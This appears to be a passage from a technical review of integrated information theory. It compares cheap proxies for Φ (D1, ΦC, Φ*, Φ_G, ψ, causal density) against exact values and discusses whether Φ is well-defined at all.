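The factor 2ⁿ − 1 is the number of possible mechanisms. The first term in the brackets limits how much a mechanism can specify about the past. If few states are reachable, many states must lead to the same one, so observing it reveals little about the state before. The second term limits how much a mechanism can specify about the future. The upper bound on mean Φ falls as D1 and D2 fall, but D1 and D2 set no lower bound. Three units that each copy their own last state have a D1 of 8 and a D2 of 0.75, the same as the ring, but the network has a Φ of zero because nothing connects the units. Pure noise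 also visits every state without being integrated.

The ceiling is much too high to show that a network's Φ is low in practice. For four units with the greatest possible differentiation, it is 120. If two of the four units are always off and the other two take all their combinations, only 4 of the 16 states are reachable, but the ceiling is still 45. Among the four-unit networks that Marshall and colleagues studied, the median of the mean Φ was 1.43. The theorem also bounds only the mean, so it doesn't rule out a high Φ in one particular state of a network with low differentiation. It explains why low scores tend to go with low Φ, but the reliability of low scores in Nilsen and colleagues' sample is an empirical finding about those networks.

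Nilsen and colleagues suggest that the direction of the cuts could also explain part of the pattern. Φ 3.0 uses one-way cuts. If A feeds B but B doesn't feed A, cutting from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ 2.0, Φ*, stochastic interaction and mutual information remove the influence in both directions, so they also count the connection from A to B and can give a positive score. This may be why a cluster of networks had high Φ* and low Φ. Nilsen and colleagues propose that future measures combine scores from many subsets of a network, because Φ 3.0 depends on what every group of units specifies, while the existing heuristic measures treat the network as a whole.

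Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were all tiny, isolated from outside input, free of noise and built from one kind of unit. The heuristic results also leave out 51 of the six-unit networks, because a computer crash corrupted the data and the team had no time to regenerate them. The team told the reviewers that the effect was negligible.

The kind of unit used in these networks may have favoured D1 in particular. A unit with no excitatory input always turns off, which removes at least half of the possible next states. It also cannot belong to the major complex, because cutting it off makes no difference. D1 and Φ can therefore fall for the same reason. The three self-copying units show that this link does not hold for networks in general.

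### Evolved networks

Marshall and colleagues tested D1 and D2 on networks with more varied logic, using animats, which are simulated agents with sensors, motors and internal units between them. A genetic algorithm evolved the animats' wiring and logic over many generations, selecting for high Φ. The final set had 56 animats, half with three internal units and half with four. After adjusting for size, mean Φ had a Pearson correlation of 0.668 with D1 and 0.452 with D2, so D1 accounted for about 45% of the variation in mean Φ and D2 for about 20%.

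These correlations are lower than those in the random networks. Nilsen and colleagues concluded that the type of unit was the likely cause, because using mean Φ instead of peak Φ hardly changed their own results and taking the whole network as the complex made little difference. But selection for integration should also have removed most unintegrated networks from the animat sample. When Nilsen and colleagues removed such networks from their own sample, along with the circular ones, D1's correlation fell to 0.703, which is close to 0.668. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different coefficients and different summaries of Φ, but their results may differ mostly because their samples contained different numbers of networks with zero Φ.

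Marshall and colleagues also asked whether an experimenter could estimate differentiation without setting the internal units by hand. They fed long random input sequences to the 46 animats whose sensors were connected and recorded the resulting internal states. The estimates differed from the true D1 by 7.8% on average and from the true D2 by 12.5%. Correlations with mean Φ were weaker than before, at 0.519 for D1 and 0.334 for D2. Lempel-Ziv complexity had a correlation of 0.406. Two measures that ignored the internal units, the entropy of the sensors and the mutual information between sensors and motors, had slightly negative correlations with mean Φ, neither of them significant. But these animats had not evolved to do anything useful in their surroundings, and Marshall and colleagues expect behaviour to matter more for agents that have.

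### A measure based on compression

*A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (Virmani and Nagaraj, 2016) proposed ΦC, a measure that avoids the search for a minimum information partition. The procedure drives a single unit with a random sequence of 200 values, records the other units, and measures how hard each one's activity is to compress. It then repeats this with a constant sequence and subtracts the second result from the first. The differences are added up over the recorded units, and ΦC is the largest total from driving any one unit. For a network of connected OR, AND and XOR gates, the totals were 0.548, 0.537 and 0.467, so ΦC was 0.548. The number of experiments equals the number of units, so it does not grow exponentially.

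Virmani and Nagaraj compared ΦC with mean Φ 3.0 in fully connected networks of OR, AND and XOR gates. They tested 10 networks of three gates, 15 of four and 21 of five. They report that the two measures rank the three-gate networks very similarly, and the larger networks similarly "to a certain extent".

This is weak evidence, because almost any measure related to the number of XOR gates would pass the test. In Virmani and Nagaraj's table of three-gate networks, mean Φ is 3.0 with three XOR gates, 2.57 with two, between 0.95 and 1.70 with one, and about 0.3 with none. Across the ten networks, the number of XOR gates has a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with mean Φ. Virmani and Nagaraj also found that they could predict mean Φ closely from the entropy of the individual gates and the number of units. A more demanding test would compare networks with the same gates but different wiring.

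They also count it as an advantage that ΦC varies little from state to state. That is useful for estimating a network's average Φ, but Φ varies a great deal between states. The three gates in the PyPhi example from the first section have a Φ of 1.92 when only A is on and 0.25 in two of their other states, and a score that is nearly the same in all eight states cannot track that difference.

### Faster searches for the minimum information partition

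Other researchers still search for the weakest cut, but with faster methods. They measure how much a cut disrupts the system using quantities that can be calculated from recordings, so the partition they look for is not the one that defines Φ 3.0.

Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, measured the information lost when a network is split in two by the mutual information between the parts. This loss is submodular, meaning that adding a unit to a small group raises it by at least as much as adding the same unit to a larger group that contains the small one. It is also symmetric, meaning that the order of the two parts doesn't matter. For losses with both properties, the existing Queyranne's algorithm always finds the minimum, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. In tests it matched an exhaustive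 search in networks of up to 16 units, the largest that could be checked. It took one second for 40 units, compared with an estimated 123 days for the exhaustive search, and under three hours for 1,000 units.

Later measures of integrated information are not submodular, so this guarantee does not apply to them. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017) tested the algorithm on two of these measures, using simulated networks of 14 units, with 100 networks in each setting. For stochastic interaction, it found the true partition every time. For geometric integrated information, which counts only influences from one part's past on the other part's present, it found the true partition in 100% of the randomly connected networks and 97% of the networks made of two separate blocks. It also did so for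 both measures in all 100 random sets of 14 electrodes from a monkey's cortex. In simulated networks too large for an exhaustive search, with 20 or 50 units depending on the measure, it always chose the same partition as a very different search method based on random sampling, which makes a shared mistake unlikely but does not rule it out.

The few failures matter for some uses, despite the 97% success rate. The two blocks have no connections between them, so the correct value of geometric integrated information is exactly zero. In the failed runs, the algorithm separated one unit from all the others and returned a positive value, about a tenth of the average over all partitions. Kitazono and colleagues consider this error too small to affect estimates of the amount of integrated information, which is reasonable. But anyone using the result to test whether the network was integrated at all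 would get the wrong answer, and the partition would be badly wrong as a guide to where the network divides.

In *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, Toker and Sommer (2016) proposed dividing a network into its modules, which are groups of densely connected units, and measuring integration across that division. They simulated 15 networks of 12 units, cut each one into two equal halves in all 462 possible ways, and checked whether the measures were higher for the intact network. They concluded that the modular division was reliable. The test shows whether a measure can distinguish an intact network from a severed one, but it doesn't show how often the modular division is the minimum information partition.

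In *Information integration in large brain networks*, Toker and Sommer (2019) acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that methods of this kind find good partitions. They used spectral clustering, which divides a network into balanced groups based on the correlations between its units. They report that it finds the exact partition in simulated networks of 14 to 16 units and in small samples of monkey recordings. It also finds good approximations in networks of 50 to 300 units, where they knew the correct partition because they had cut the networks in half. The module-finding algorithm from their earlier paper gave much weaker results.

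The success rates in these papers are hard to compare because the researchers define the correct partition differently. Toker and Sommer divide the loss by the entropy of the smaller-entropy part, to avoid partitions that merely split off one unit. Kitazono and colleagues do not, and they point out that even mutual information can stop being submodular after such a division. Version 4.0 of integrated information theory also divides the loss before choosing a partition, but by the number of connections, so a fast search that works for the undivided loss may not work there.

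Nilsen and colleagues searched every two-part division when they calculated stochastic interaction and mutual information, so search errors cannot explain why these measures had correlations of only 0.537 and 0.306 with peak Φ. Faster algorithms make it possible to calculate these quantities for large networks, but they don't solve the larger problem that, in small networks, the quantities themselves are poor substitutes for Φ 3.0.

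### The missing test against version 4.0

All of these comparisons with exact Φ use version 3.0, and nobody appears to have published a similar test for version 4.0. Such a test is feasible, since He and colleagues calculated φs exactly for thousands of small networks. They compared it with a variant that selects the cut with the least total damage, to isolate the effect of dividing by the number of connections. That comparison doesn't show how well D1 or Φ* would perform in a test against version 4.0.

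One change in version 4.0, allowing cuts into more than two parts, may matter little. When Nilsen and colleagues allowed such cuts in some of their networks, the results still accounted for 97% of the variation in ordinary peak Φ and 92% of the variation from state to state. The effect of the other changes is unknown. Theoretical work suggests some new candidates for a proxy. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) derives limits on the quantities in version 4.0 and finds that they are closely related to the number of causal connections, which is easy to count when the wiring is known. But this result concerns which values are possible and does not establish how well a count of connections would rank actual networks.

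Researchers could not reuse the 2,032 networks with the newest definition, because those networks have no noise and would all have a φs of zero under the 2025 revision. A new test would need noisy units, such as those in the examples that Albantakis and colleagues use, which turn on with a probability that rises smoothly with their input. In such a network, any state has a nonzero probability of following any other. D1, the heuristic measure that did best after the simple networks were removed, would then be 2ⁿ for every network of n units and would contain no information about φs beyond the network's size.

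## Cheap measures compared with one another

If a network is too large for researchers to compute Φ exactly, they can only compare proxies with one another. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures that need only a recording of a system's activity and found that no two agreed in every case. Much of the disagreement comes from how the measures are defined, and it appears even in systems small enough to work out by hand.

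### Five ways to compare a whole with its parts

Let X be the state of a system at one time step and X′ its state at the next. Let X₁ and X₂ be the states of its two parts after a cut. The mutual information I(X;X′) is the total information the system carries from one step to the next. It does not measure integration, as the copying networks in the first section showed.

Whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts what the parts carry forward separately:

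Φ = I(X;X′) − I(X₁;X₁′) − I(X₂;X₂′)

In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) adapted their measure from version 2.0 of integrated information theory. Version 2.0 treats all previous states as equally likely, an assumption with no unique equivalent for continuous signals such as voltages. Barrett and Seth instead used how often each state actually occurs, so their measure describes what a system does rather than what it has the capacity to do.

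Stochastic interaction uses uncertainty instead:

Φ̃ = H(X₁|X₁′) + H(X₂|X₂′) − H(X|X′)

This is the extra uncertainty about the previous state from tracing each part back separately. Under the assumptions of version 2.0, the two formulas give the same number. With observed frequencies, Φ̃ is larger by I(X₁;X₂), the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. Anything that makes the parts resemble each other, including a shared outside influence, can therefore raise Φ̃.

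Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, argued that integrated information should never be negative and should never exceed the total information. Whole-minus-sum Φ can break the first rule and stochastic interaction the second, so they proposed a measure that satisfies both, Φ*. Imagine an observer who knows the present state and tries to work out the previous one. With the true probabilities p(x′|x), the observer can extract all of I(X;X′). An observer who assumes that the parts are independent uses q(x′|x) = p(x₁′|x₁) p(x₂′|x₂) instead and extracts an amount I*, which is never larger. Φ* is the difference, I(X;X′) − I*. To find I*, one takes the largest value over β of

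−Σ p(x′) log [Σ p(x) q(x′|x)ᵝ] + Σ p(x,x′) log q(x′|x)ᵝ

where the exponent β adjusts how much confidence the observer places in the wrong probabilities.

Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q) between the actual joint distribution of X and X′ and any distribution q in which each part's next state depends only on its own present state. Unlike the model behind Φ*, q can keep correlations between the parts as long as neither influences the other.

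Causal density is the average transfer entropy over all r(r − 1) ordered pairs of r parts. Transfer entropy here measures how much one part's present state helps predict another's next state, given the present state of every part except the first.

### Synergy and the missing equation

The sixth measure, integrated synergy or ψ, comes from partial information decomposition, which divides up the information that several sources give about a target. With two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Z, the information has four parts. Redundancy, R, is the information that either source gives on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information that only X₁ or only X₂ gives, and synergy, S, is available only from both together. If Z is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, neither flip alone gives any information about Z but the two together determine it, so the whole bit is synergy.

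The shares must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁;Z) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Z) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Z) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Ordinary information theory supplies the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Solving for them requires a definition of one, usually R, and researchers have not agreed on which definition is correct.

The simplest definition of redundancy is the minimum rule, which sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Z) and I(X₂;Z). Synergy is then whatever the weaker source adds once the stronger one is known. The rule compares only how much information the sources give, not what the information is about. For example, the target might consist of today's weather and the result of a football match. If one source gives one bit about the weather and the other gives one bit about the match, the rule treats the two bits as the same bit.

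*Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* notes that several rival decompositions reduce to the rule for single variables with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is partly why neuroscientists use it. But the target of ψ is the next state of a whole network, and Mediano and colleagues had to extend the rule to such targets. The agreement among decompositions therefore does not justify their use of it.

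Griffith and Koch proposed a different rule. They consider every joint distribution that preserves each source's own relation to the target, and find the one in which the sources together give the least information about the target. That minimum is the sources' combined information, and synergy is the amount by which the actual total exceeds it.

Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, defined ψ with the present states of the parts as the sources and the next state of the whole system as the target. ψ is the total information minus the parts' combined information, so its value depends on the rule for redundancy.

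### Three systems of two bits

In system A, each of two bits copies the other. In system B, each bit copies itself. All four states are equally likely in both systems. System C follows the same rule as B, but only the states 00 and 11 occur, each half the time.

In A, the present state determines the next one, so the total information is 2 bits. Each bit's present value gives no information about its own next value, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. Knowing one bit's present value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its own previous value, while knowing both values leaves none, so stochastic interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Each bit gives 1 bit of information about the other's next value, so causal density is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

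In B, the total is also 2 bits, but each part carries 1 bit forward by itself, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Each bit's present value determines its previous value, so stochastic interaction is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Neither bit helps predict the other, so causal density is 0. In C, the whole system holds only 1 bit, because the second bit repeats the first. Each part still carries 1 bit forward, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The other two measures are 0 for the same reasons as in B.

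Φ* for A is calculated with the probabilities used by an observer who ignores the influence between the bits, which are ¼ for every next state. The two terms of the formula then cancel for every β, so I* is 0 and Φ* is 2. In B and C, that observer's probabilities are correct, so Φ* is 0. Φ_G is also 0 in B and C, because there is no influence to remove. In A, Φ_G is only 1 bit, because exchanging the two bits never changes whether they are equal, and the model q can preserve this even though neither bit may influence the other. The best q therefore assigns a probability of ½ to each of two possible next states. One of them is the actual next state, which has a probability of 1 in the real system, so Φ_G is log₂(1/½) = 1.

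For ψ, the calculation is the same in A and B. Each bit alone gives 1 bit of information about the next state of the pair, and together they give 2. The three equations then require U₁ = U₂ = 1 − R and S = R, which any R from 0 to 1 satisfies. The minimum rule sets R = 1, so ψ is 1. Griffith and Koch's rule gives a ψ of 0. Because each source's relation to the target is an exact copy, only the actual joint distribution preserves both relations, and the combined information is 2. In C, one bit alone gives all the information, so ψ is 0 under both rules.

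| Measure (bits) | A: each copies the other | B: each copies itself | C: each copies itself, always equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Stochastic interaction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ_G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal density | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ, minimum rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ψ, Griffith and Koch's rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing passes between the bits in B or C, so the correct value for both is zero. Whole-minus-sum Φ is nonzero in C, and ψ under the minimum rule is nonzero in B.

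ψ also gives A and B the same score whichever rule one chooses. The measure divides the present state into parts but treats the next state as a single target, so it makes no difference which bit holds the information afterwards, and that is the only difference between A and B. Griffith regards this as an advantage, on the grounds that copying is not cooperation. The average version 2.0 value for a four-unit ring in which each unit copies its neighbour is 2 bits. It is only 1.65 bits for a network in which every unit depends on all four and each has a different threshold. Griffith thinks that the second network is more integrated in any useful sense. ψ need not rank the ring higher, since the accepted properties of redundancy place it between 0 and 1 bit for the ring and between 0.78 and 1 for the other network. But someone who thinks that two units driving each other are integrated will count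 a score of zero for A as a failure. More data cannot resolve that disagreement.

If the bits in system A started out equal, they would stay equal, and a recording of them would be identical to a recording of system C. None of the six measures, nor any other measure calculated from the recording alone, could then distinguish the two systems, even though the bits influence each other in only one of them.

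### Different kinds of integration

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond integrated information*, explain the disagreements by extending partial information decomposition to the next state as well as the present one. Two parts can hold a piece of information redundantly, in the first part only, in the second part only, or synergistically. Since the way they hold it can change from one step to the next, there are 4 × 4 = 16 kinds of information flow. Even with a redundancy rule for single targets, there are only 15 equations for the 16 unknowns, so the method needs one more definition.

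They give three two-bit systems in which whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit:

- The second bit copies the first, and the first becomes random.
- The first bit becomes the exclusive-or of the two, and the second becomes random.
- Both bits become random, except that they stay equal if they were equal and different if they were different.

Causal density and Φ_G are positive for the first two systems and zero for the third. ψ is zero for the first and positive for the other two. A researcher who had only the whole-minus-sum values would conclude that the three systems were equally integrated, although information moves differently in each.

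The same analysis explains why system C scores −1. Both parts hold the same bit, and the formula subtracts it twice. A corrected version adds the doubly redundant information back and gives 0 for C. The paper concludes that each measure responds to a different mixture of the 16 kinds, so the measures are not competing approximations of one quantity.

### Two connected nodes with shared noise

Mediano and colleagues wanted to know how much these differences matter in less artificial systems. They used networks whose nodes take continuous values and change according to

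Xₜ₊₁ = A Xₜ + εₜ

where A is a matrix of connection weights and εₜ is Gaussian noise. The noise in different nodes has a correlation c, as if part of it came from a common source. One can calculate the measures from A and the noise without simulating a recording, so sampling error plays no part in the results.

In the smallest network, two nodes influence themselves and each other, all with the same weight, a. Mediano and colleagues varied a from 0 to just below 0.5, where the activity would grow without limit, and c from 0 to just below 1. As c approaches 1, the two nodes become copies of each other, and they argue that a good measure should then approach zero. With a = 0.4, the formulas give these values in bits:

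| Measure | Independent noise (c = 0) | Strongly shared noise (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| ψ, minimum rule | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Φ* | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Φ_G | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.02 |

As shared noise increases, only ψ, Φ* and causal density fall towards zero. They also rise with the coupling strength a, as Mediano and colleagues think they should. Stochastic interaction quadruples and ends up above the total information, which breaks Oizumi and colleagues' second rule. Φ_G does not change, although one of the paper's reviewers reported that it falls in systems with discrete states.

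These trends do not hold for all networks. In an eight-node network that Barrett and Seth had optimised for high whole-minus-sum Φ, ψ rose slightly as shared noise increased, instead of falling, and whole-minus-sum Φ stayed positive.

### Ranking six networks

Mediano and colleagues next compared six eight-node networks with independent noise. Two had been optimised for whole-minus-sum Φ, one with connections of varying weight and one with equal weights. The others were a one-way ring, a two-way ring, a two-way ring with two added long-range connections (the "small-world" network) and a fully connected network. To make the networks comparable, they scaled each matrix A so that its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, was 0.9. The spectral radius sets how slowly activity dies away. The table ranks the networks, with 1 for the highest value.

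| Measure | One-way ring | Optimised, varying weights | Optimised, equal weights | Two-way ring | Small-world | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total information, Φ_G, ψ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Small-world index | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Mediano and colleagues describe the alignment between total information, Φ_G, Φ* and ψ as remarkable, because these quantities behaved so differently when a and c varied. They call it initially encouraging for practical use. But Φ* agrees less closely with the other three than with some measures outside the group. Its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the ranking by the other three and 0.89 with the ranking by stochastic interaction and causal density. It is identical to the ranking by whole-minus-sum Φ,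 which Mediano and colleagues call erratic. Most of the agreement between the measures comes from the same two networks ranking at the top and the fully connected one at the bottom on all of them.

Stochastic interaction and causal density also rank the six networks with independent noise identically. But with two nodes, they moved in opposite directions as the shared noise increased, so agreement on the six networks is a poor guide to whether measures will still agree when the noise changes.

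The last row of the table is the small-world index, which depends only on a network's wiring. It is high when nodes form tight clusters but short paths still connect distant ones. Mediano and colleagues report that its ranking has a correlation of about −0.4 with the rankings by total information, Φ_G, Φ* and ψ, and conclude that more structurally complex networks integrate less information. The correlations calculated from their printed ranks are weaker. For total information, Φ_G and ψ, the squared differences in rank add up to 42, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 42)/(6 × 35) = −0.2. For Φ* it is 0.03. With only six networks, a correlation would need to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table therefore gives no sign that these measures tend to be higher in networks with a higher small-world index, and too little evidence to conclude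 that they tend to be lower.

The ranking also depends on the overall strength of the connections, even when their pattern stays the same. With a spectral radius of 0.9, the one-way ring has the highest whole-minus-sum Φ. With 0.5, the value Barrett and Seth used when they optimised their networks, the two optimised networks rank highest. A researcher comparing the integration of two brain networks would therefore need to know how strong the coupling is, and choosing a different standard strength could reverse the answer.

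### Random networks

Six hand-picked networks are a small sample, so Mediano and colleagues also generated random ones. They varied the density of connections and the noise correlation, and averaged each measure over 50 networks for every combination, again with a spectral radius of 0.9. As the noise correlation increased, whole-minus-sum Φ, ψ and causal density fell, while stochastic interaction, Φ* and Φ_G rose. Φ* had fallen with noise correlation in the two-node network, so the direction of its response depends on the network.

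All the measures except Φ_G were highest at an intermediate density. When Mediano and colleagues plotted the measures against the average correlation between nodes, Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density peaked in the middle of the range, stochastic interaction mostly rose, and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell. They interpret a peak in the middle as a sign of dynamical complexity, meaning that the parts of a system act together while remaining distinct. They consider such a peak necessary but not sufficient for a measure of dynamical complexity.

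### Cuts, divisors and a wrong formula

Published values of these measures are even harder to compare than the results above suggest, because the measures were originally defined with different ways of partitioning the system. Whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction use a minimum information partition, chosen after dividing the loss from each partition by a normalising factor. ψ uses the loss without normalising it. Φ*, Φ_G and causal density are calculated with every unit as a separate part, so there is no search for a minimum. Different published results for Φ* and whole-minus-sum Φ may therefore come from the formula, the partition or the normalising factor.

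To separate these causes, Mediano and colleagues applied the same rule to every measure that involves a cut. They considered only cuts into two equal halves and took the smallest loss, without normalizing it. For eight nodes, that leaves 35 of the 127 possible bipartitions. Using one rule makes the comparison of formulas fair, but most of the formulas are no longer in the form other researchers use. The rule also finds the wrong minimum for a network whose weakest link separates one node from the other seven, or three from the other five. Large networks remain intractable because the number of even cuts grows exponentially, reaching 92,378 for 20 nodes. The paper incorrectly gives the growth as quadratic.

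Comparing uneven cuts requires a divisor, usually the entropy of whichever part has less, as in Toker and Sommer. For continuous signals, that entropy depends on the units of measurement, so converting a recording from volts to millivolts can change which cut has the smallest ratio. Mediano and colleagues add that such divisors make the results unstable when the network changes slightly.

Oizumi and colleagues published a formula for calculating Φ* from Gaussian signals, the version most people with brain recordings would use. Mediano and colleagues found that the formula was wrong, derived a new one and checked it by numerical integration. The original paper's simulations matched the corrected formula, so the error seems to have been in the printed equation and not in the original program. But anyone who wrote new software from the printed equation would have calculated a different quantity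 and called it Φ*.

### What agreement can show without the target

Mediano and colleagues consider three of the six measures (ψ, Φ* and causal density) to be theoretically sound and empirically adequate measures of dynamical complexity, and they recommend developing them further. In the preprint, they had called the same three adequate measures of integrated information. The published wording is more defensible, because they tested the measures against their expectations about dynamical complexity and never against an exact value of Φ. They also advise caution about treating any of the six as an approximation of the Φ in versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the theory.

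When measures agree with one another, they may all be tracking the target or all be tracking something else. In the ranking of six networks, an obvious candidate for that other quantity is total information, a control that doesn't measure integration but ranks the networks exactly as ψ and Φ_G do. Whole-minus-sum Φ, ψ and Φ* all start from total information and subtract something, and Φ_G can never exceed it. The measures are therefore not independent, and they would agree in the same way if they mainly reflected how much information the networks carry forward.

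Disagreement between measures is more informative than agreement. If one measure rises and another falls when the noise becomes more correlated, they cannot both be moving in the same direction as the target. We can conclude this without knowing the target's value, but we cannot tell which measure is wrong. That requires cases in which the correct value is known, such as the small networks in which Nilsen and colleagues compared stochastic interaction and Φ* with exact Φ 3.0.

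Two parts that do not influence each other have zero integrated information, so some correct values are also known without computation. Suppose each of two unconnected Gaussian nodes keeps 0.8 of its last value, which gives the pair the same spectral radius as the connected pair in the earlier table. With independent noise, ψ under the minimum rule is 0.74 bits, compared with 0.28 for the connected pair, so it wrongly ranks the unconnected pair higher. The other five measures are correctly zero. With a noise correlation of 0.9, ψ is still 0.74, stochastic interaction is 1.20 and Φ* is 0.60, although the nodes share only an outside source of noise. Of the three measures that Mediano and colleagues recommend, only causal density is zero in both cases.

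Causal density fails a different test, because it counts one-way influence, for which Φ 3.0 is zero. If one bit copies another and nothing flows back, causal density is 0.5 bits, and whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction, Φ* and Φ_G are all 1 bit. ψ is correctly zero in this case. But under the minimum rule, ψ is wrong for two bits that each copy themselves, and under Griffith and Koch's rule, it is zero even for two bits that copy each other, although they form a loop and have a positive Φ 3.0. Each of the six measures therefore misclassifies some two-bit system as integrated or not integrated when Φ 3.0 is the target. Version 2.0 counts the one-way copy as integrated, so five of those answers become correct when it is the target instead.

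## Whether there is one definite quantity to track, and whether it is needed

The comparisons in the last two sections assume that Φ has a value for every system and that a measure is useful only if it tracks that value. Both assumptions can be challenged. The argument against the first is that the value of Φ depends on choices that integrated information theory does not settle, so many systems have no definite value for a proxy to track.

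### Systems for which the formula gives no answer

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, give the clearest support for the claim about unsettled choices. They set computing time aside and ask whether version 3.0 of the theory gives Φ a definite value at all. They argue that this value must not depend on how an observer describes the system, because the theory treats Φ as a fundamental physical quantity, like mass or charge. They find three problems.

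The earth mover's distance requires a distance between any two states. For on-off units, integrated information theory uses the number of units that have to flip. For units with more levels, several distances are reasonable, and they can rank states differently, so Φ depends on which one is used. Suppose two units both start at level 0. The distance to another state could be the sum of the two changes, the straight-line distance, or the larger change. The state with levels 3 and 4 is then 7, 5 or 4 away, while the state with levels 5 and 0 is 5 away under every rule.

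Continuous quantities cause a different problem because the calculation treats all previous states as equally likely, and no such distribution exists over an unbounded range, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Dividing the voltage into bands would help only if the theory had a rule for choosing the bands and a proof that Φ stays finite as they get narrower.

The last problem is memory, because the formula needs the probability of each next state given the present state alone. Barrett and Mediano consider a quantity that moves up or down by 1 at random, while the observer records only whether it is above a threshold. If it is 1 above, it has an even chance of staying above, and if it is 2 or more above, it always stays above. So the probability that "above" follows "above" is 1 − q/2, where q is the chance that a quantity recorded as "above" is exactly 1 above the threshold. The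 present record does not determine q, and one cannot treat all starting values as equally likely because there are infinitely many.

Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, points out that one can often remove memory by including enough of the past in the state description. A classical physical system described in full detail over a short enough time step has no memory at all. But this does not make Φ well defined, because the theory takes the maximum over every possible graining, meaning every choice of units, time step and states, and a single graining with memory leaves that maximum undefined. Barrett and colleagues argue that version 4.0 has the same problem, and that the formula therefore gives no output for a brain, whose activity has memory under the grainings that neuroscientists typically use.

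### Ties that leave several values

Small on-off networks without memory avoid these problems, but the version 3.0 calculation can still give more than one answer for them. It assigns each mechanism the purview with the highest φ, and several purviews may tie. Choosing between them doesn't change φ, but it does affect Φ, because the final step compares whole probability distributions, which differ between the tied purviews. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) drew attention to the problem. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, traces it to the theory's requirement that each mechanism have exactly one cause and one effect. Moon defends the requirement by arguing that a mechanism with two causes might contribute both red and blue to the same spot in someone's visual field, and that experiences do not overlap in this way. If Moon is right, the theory cannot resolve a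 tie simply by keeping both purviews.

In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) analyze a network of one AND gate and one OR gate, both off, with each gate taking input from both. The cause of the AND gate's state could be the past of either gate or of the two together, since all three tie at a φ of 1/6. Hanson and Walker then measure how far this concept is from one that carries no information. If they use both gates for the cause and the effect, the distributions are 1/3 and 1/2 away, which gives (1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36. If they use only the AND gate's own past and future, the result is half as much, (1/6 + 1/4) × 1/6 = 5/72. Following every tie through the full calculation gives 83 possible values of Φ for these two gates, including zero.

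They repeated this for ten systems with published values, and only one, a pair of copying units, had a single possible value of Φ. A three-unit model of the cell cycle in fission yeast had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, including the published value of 0.09. Three of the ten systems allowed both zero and positive values, so the definition does not settle whether they are integrated. The counts probably overstate the disagreement between sensible rules for breaking ties, because the program tries every combination of choices before and after a cut, including combinations that settle the same tie in two different ways.

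PyPhi breaks ties by taking the largest of the tied purviews and, if they are the same size, the first one it reaches. Nilsen and colleagues used PyPhi, so their correlations show how well measures track Φ under this rule. Moon would instead reject all the tied purviews, but that gives a Φ of zero for the AND and OR gates, although each of them combines two inputs. *Computing Integrated Information* proposes calculating Φ from the φ values alone. Hanson and Walker object that this discards the shapes of the distributions, which the theory uses to describe what an experience is like.

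Hanson and Walker also argue that ties must become more common as networks grow, because the number of purviews outgrows the number of possible φ values. Their argument contains a counting error. They say that n units of probability can be spread over n states in at most n² ways, but each unit can go to any of the n states, so the limit is nⁿ, which is far more than the number of purviews. Exact ties may therefore be rare in large networks, especially if the connections are noisy and unequal. But Φ could still be unstable in a network close to a tie, since a tiny change might switch the purview, much as tiny changes switched the selected cut in the networks that He and colleagues studied.

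### Hundreds of possible formulas

Tegmark asked how many measures of integration one could reasonably define. Each measure compares a system's actual behaviour with that of two disconnected parts, and defining it takes four choices: how to construct the disconnected version (five options), which states to compare (four), what to treat as known about the present (three) and how to measure the difference between two distributions (seven). These combine to give 420 measures, many of which are always zero, undefined or identical to others. After discarding those with serious flaws, such as a positive score for two independent parts, Tegmark had seven attractive options left. They include Φ 3.0, Φ* and a measure that equals stochastic interaction when a system's statistics do not change over time.

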